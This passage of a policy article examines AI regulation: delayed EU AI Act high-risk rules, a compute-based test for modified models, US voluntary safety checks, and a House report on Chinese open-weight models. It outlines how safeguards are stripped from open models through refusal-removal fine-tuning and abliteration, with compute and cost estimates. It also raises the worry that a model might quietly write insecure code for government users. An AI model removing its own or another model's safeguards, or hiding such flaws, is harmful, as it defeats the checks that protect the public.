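These high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. Vendors of hiring software would therefore have 16 more months to prepare, and job applicants would get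 the protections that much later.

### The one-third test for modified models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and GLM, whatever products they are used in. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones in the EU have had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for free models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose wider risks to society. Their makers must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

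A firm that modifies someone else's model might also have these duties. Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Its duties then cover only its own changes, although changing one of the largest models this much can also make the firm subject to the safety duties.

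This test makes sense for a company that adds major new abilities through months of training, but removing safeguards takes very little computing. For example, a model might use 30 billion parameters for each token and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives the following totals.

| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
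| One-third threshold | Original training ÷ 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, three times each | 6 × 30 billion × 30 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning would have to be about 220,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Abliteration needs even less computation. The modifier runs some prompts through the model, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the parameters to remove it. Running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 200 million times below the threshold.

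Vonk put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If all of that went on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, it would pay for 600 hours, or at most about 2 × 10²¹ operations at the chip's usual precision for training. The guidelines provide substitute thresholds for modifiers who can't find out how much computing the original training used. The lowest is a third of 10²³ operations, about 15 times what $1,200 would buy.

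The Commission had a good reason for setting the threshold high. Thousands of firms fine-tune models to answer customers' questions or write in a company's style, and requiring each of them to document a new model would cost a lot and protect few people. But the threshold is based on computing power, which mostly measures how much work the modifier did and is a poor guide to how dangerous the modified model is.

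The Commission calls its test indicative and could treat an unusually dangerous modification differently, but a vendor reading the guidelines would reasonably expect to stay below the threshold. A better test would also depend on whether the modifier had deliberately removed safeguards. The Act already uses a similar test for high-risk systems, based on whether an unplanned change affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose.

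A company that sold an unrestricted model in Europe would still have some duties. For instance, it would have to make sure users of any chatbot it offered knew they were talking to a machine, and it would face the high-risk rules if it marketed the model for hiring or policing. The model's original developer would remain responsible for the version it released, but could not restore safeguards that others had removed.

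### Voluntary checks in the United States

No US federal law imposes comparable duties on model makers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. In August the administration added a framework under which the largest US developers would submit new models for a safety check before release. Gizmodo reported in September that the government had not published details of the check and that all open-source models were exempt.

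"Voluntary" may overstate how free Anthropic and OpenAI are to refuse, since the government might shut down their products without warning. Mayer Brown notes that two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Z.ai has much less to fear because people have already downloaded its models.

The exemption helps small developers and universities publish their work without waiting for officials. But a check before release is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The developer of a hosted model can quickly change its filters after release if testers find that it will help design a pathogen.

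The government has also relied on public promises. According to Wright, technology leaders signed a document on policing themselves at a White House summit in September, and Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". Companies that did not sign, including most small vendors, do not have that obligation.

### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, proposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many vendors depend on. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use these models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. It recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives. *US companies' use of Chinese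 open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, told the committees how they use the models.

The recommendations are not law. If the government adopted them, they would affect integrators that build on GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek and sell to federal agencies or their contractors. A security firm that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to analyze break-ins and has one customer at the Department of Energy would have to replace the model for that customer. It would probably replace it for everyone rather than maintain two products. A competitor using OpenAI's gpt-oss or a Mistral model would gain an advantage without changing its product.

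The effect would also depend on how the government defined contract work. A narrow rule would cover only the product an agency buys, while a broad one could stop a contractor's programmers from using a coding tool built on a Chinese model, even for private customers. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic raised the same question, and Hegseth's first version covered far more than the one that survived. Either rule would be hard to enforce, because an integrator may not know which model its supplier started from.

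The chairs compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is weaker for software because there is no physical equipment to remove. A company can often switch models in days if its product uses a standard connection, though it would have to repeat its testing and any fine-tuning.

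The chairs make a better argument when they warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running a model on American computers keeps its users' data away from China, but it would not prevent the model from writing subtly insecure code for a government customer. An American model could have hidden flaws too, but a US agency could more easily question the company that trained it.

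The committees admit that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Until it has one, a ban would take a useful tool away from some federal contractors. These include security teams that turn to Chinese models, as Hugging Face did, when American hosted models refuse their requests.
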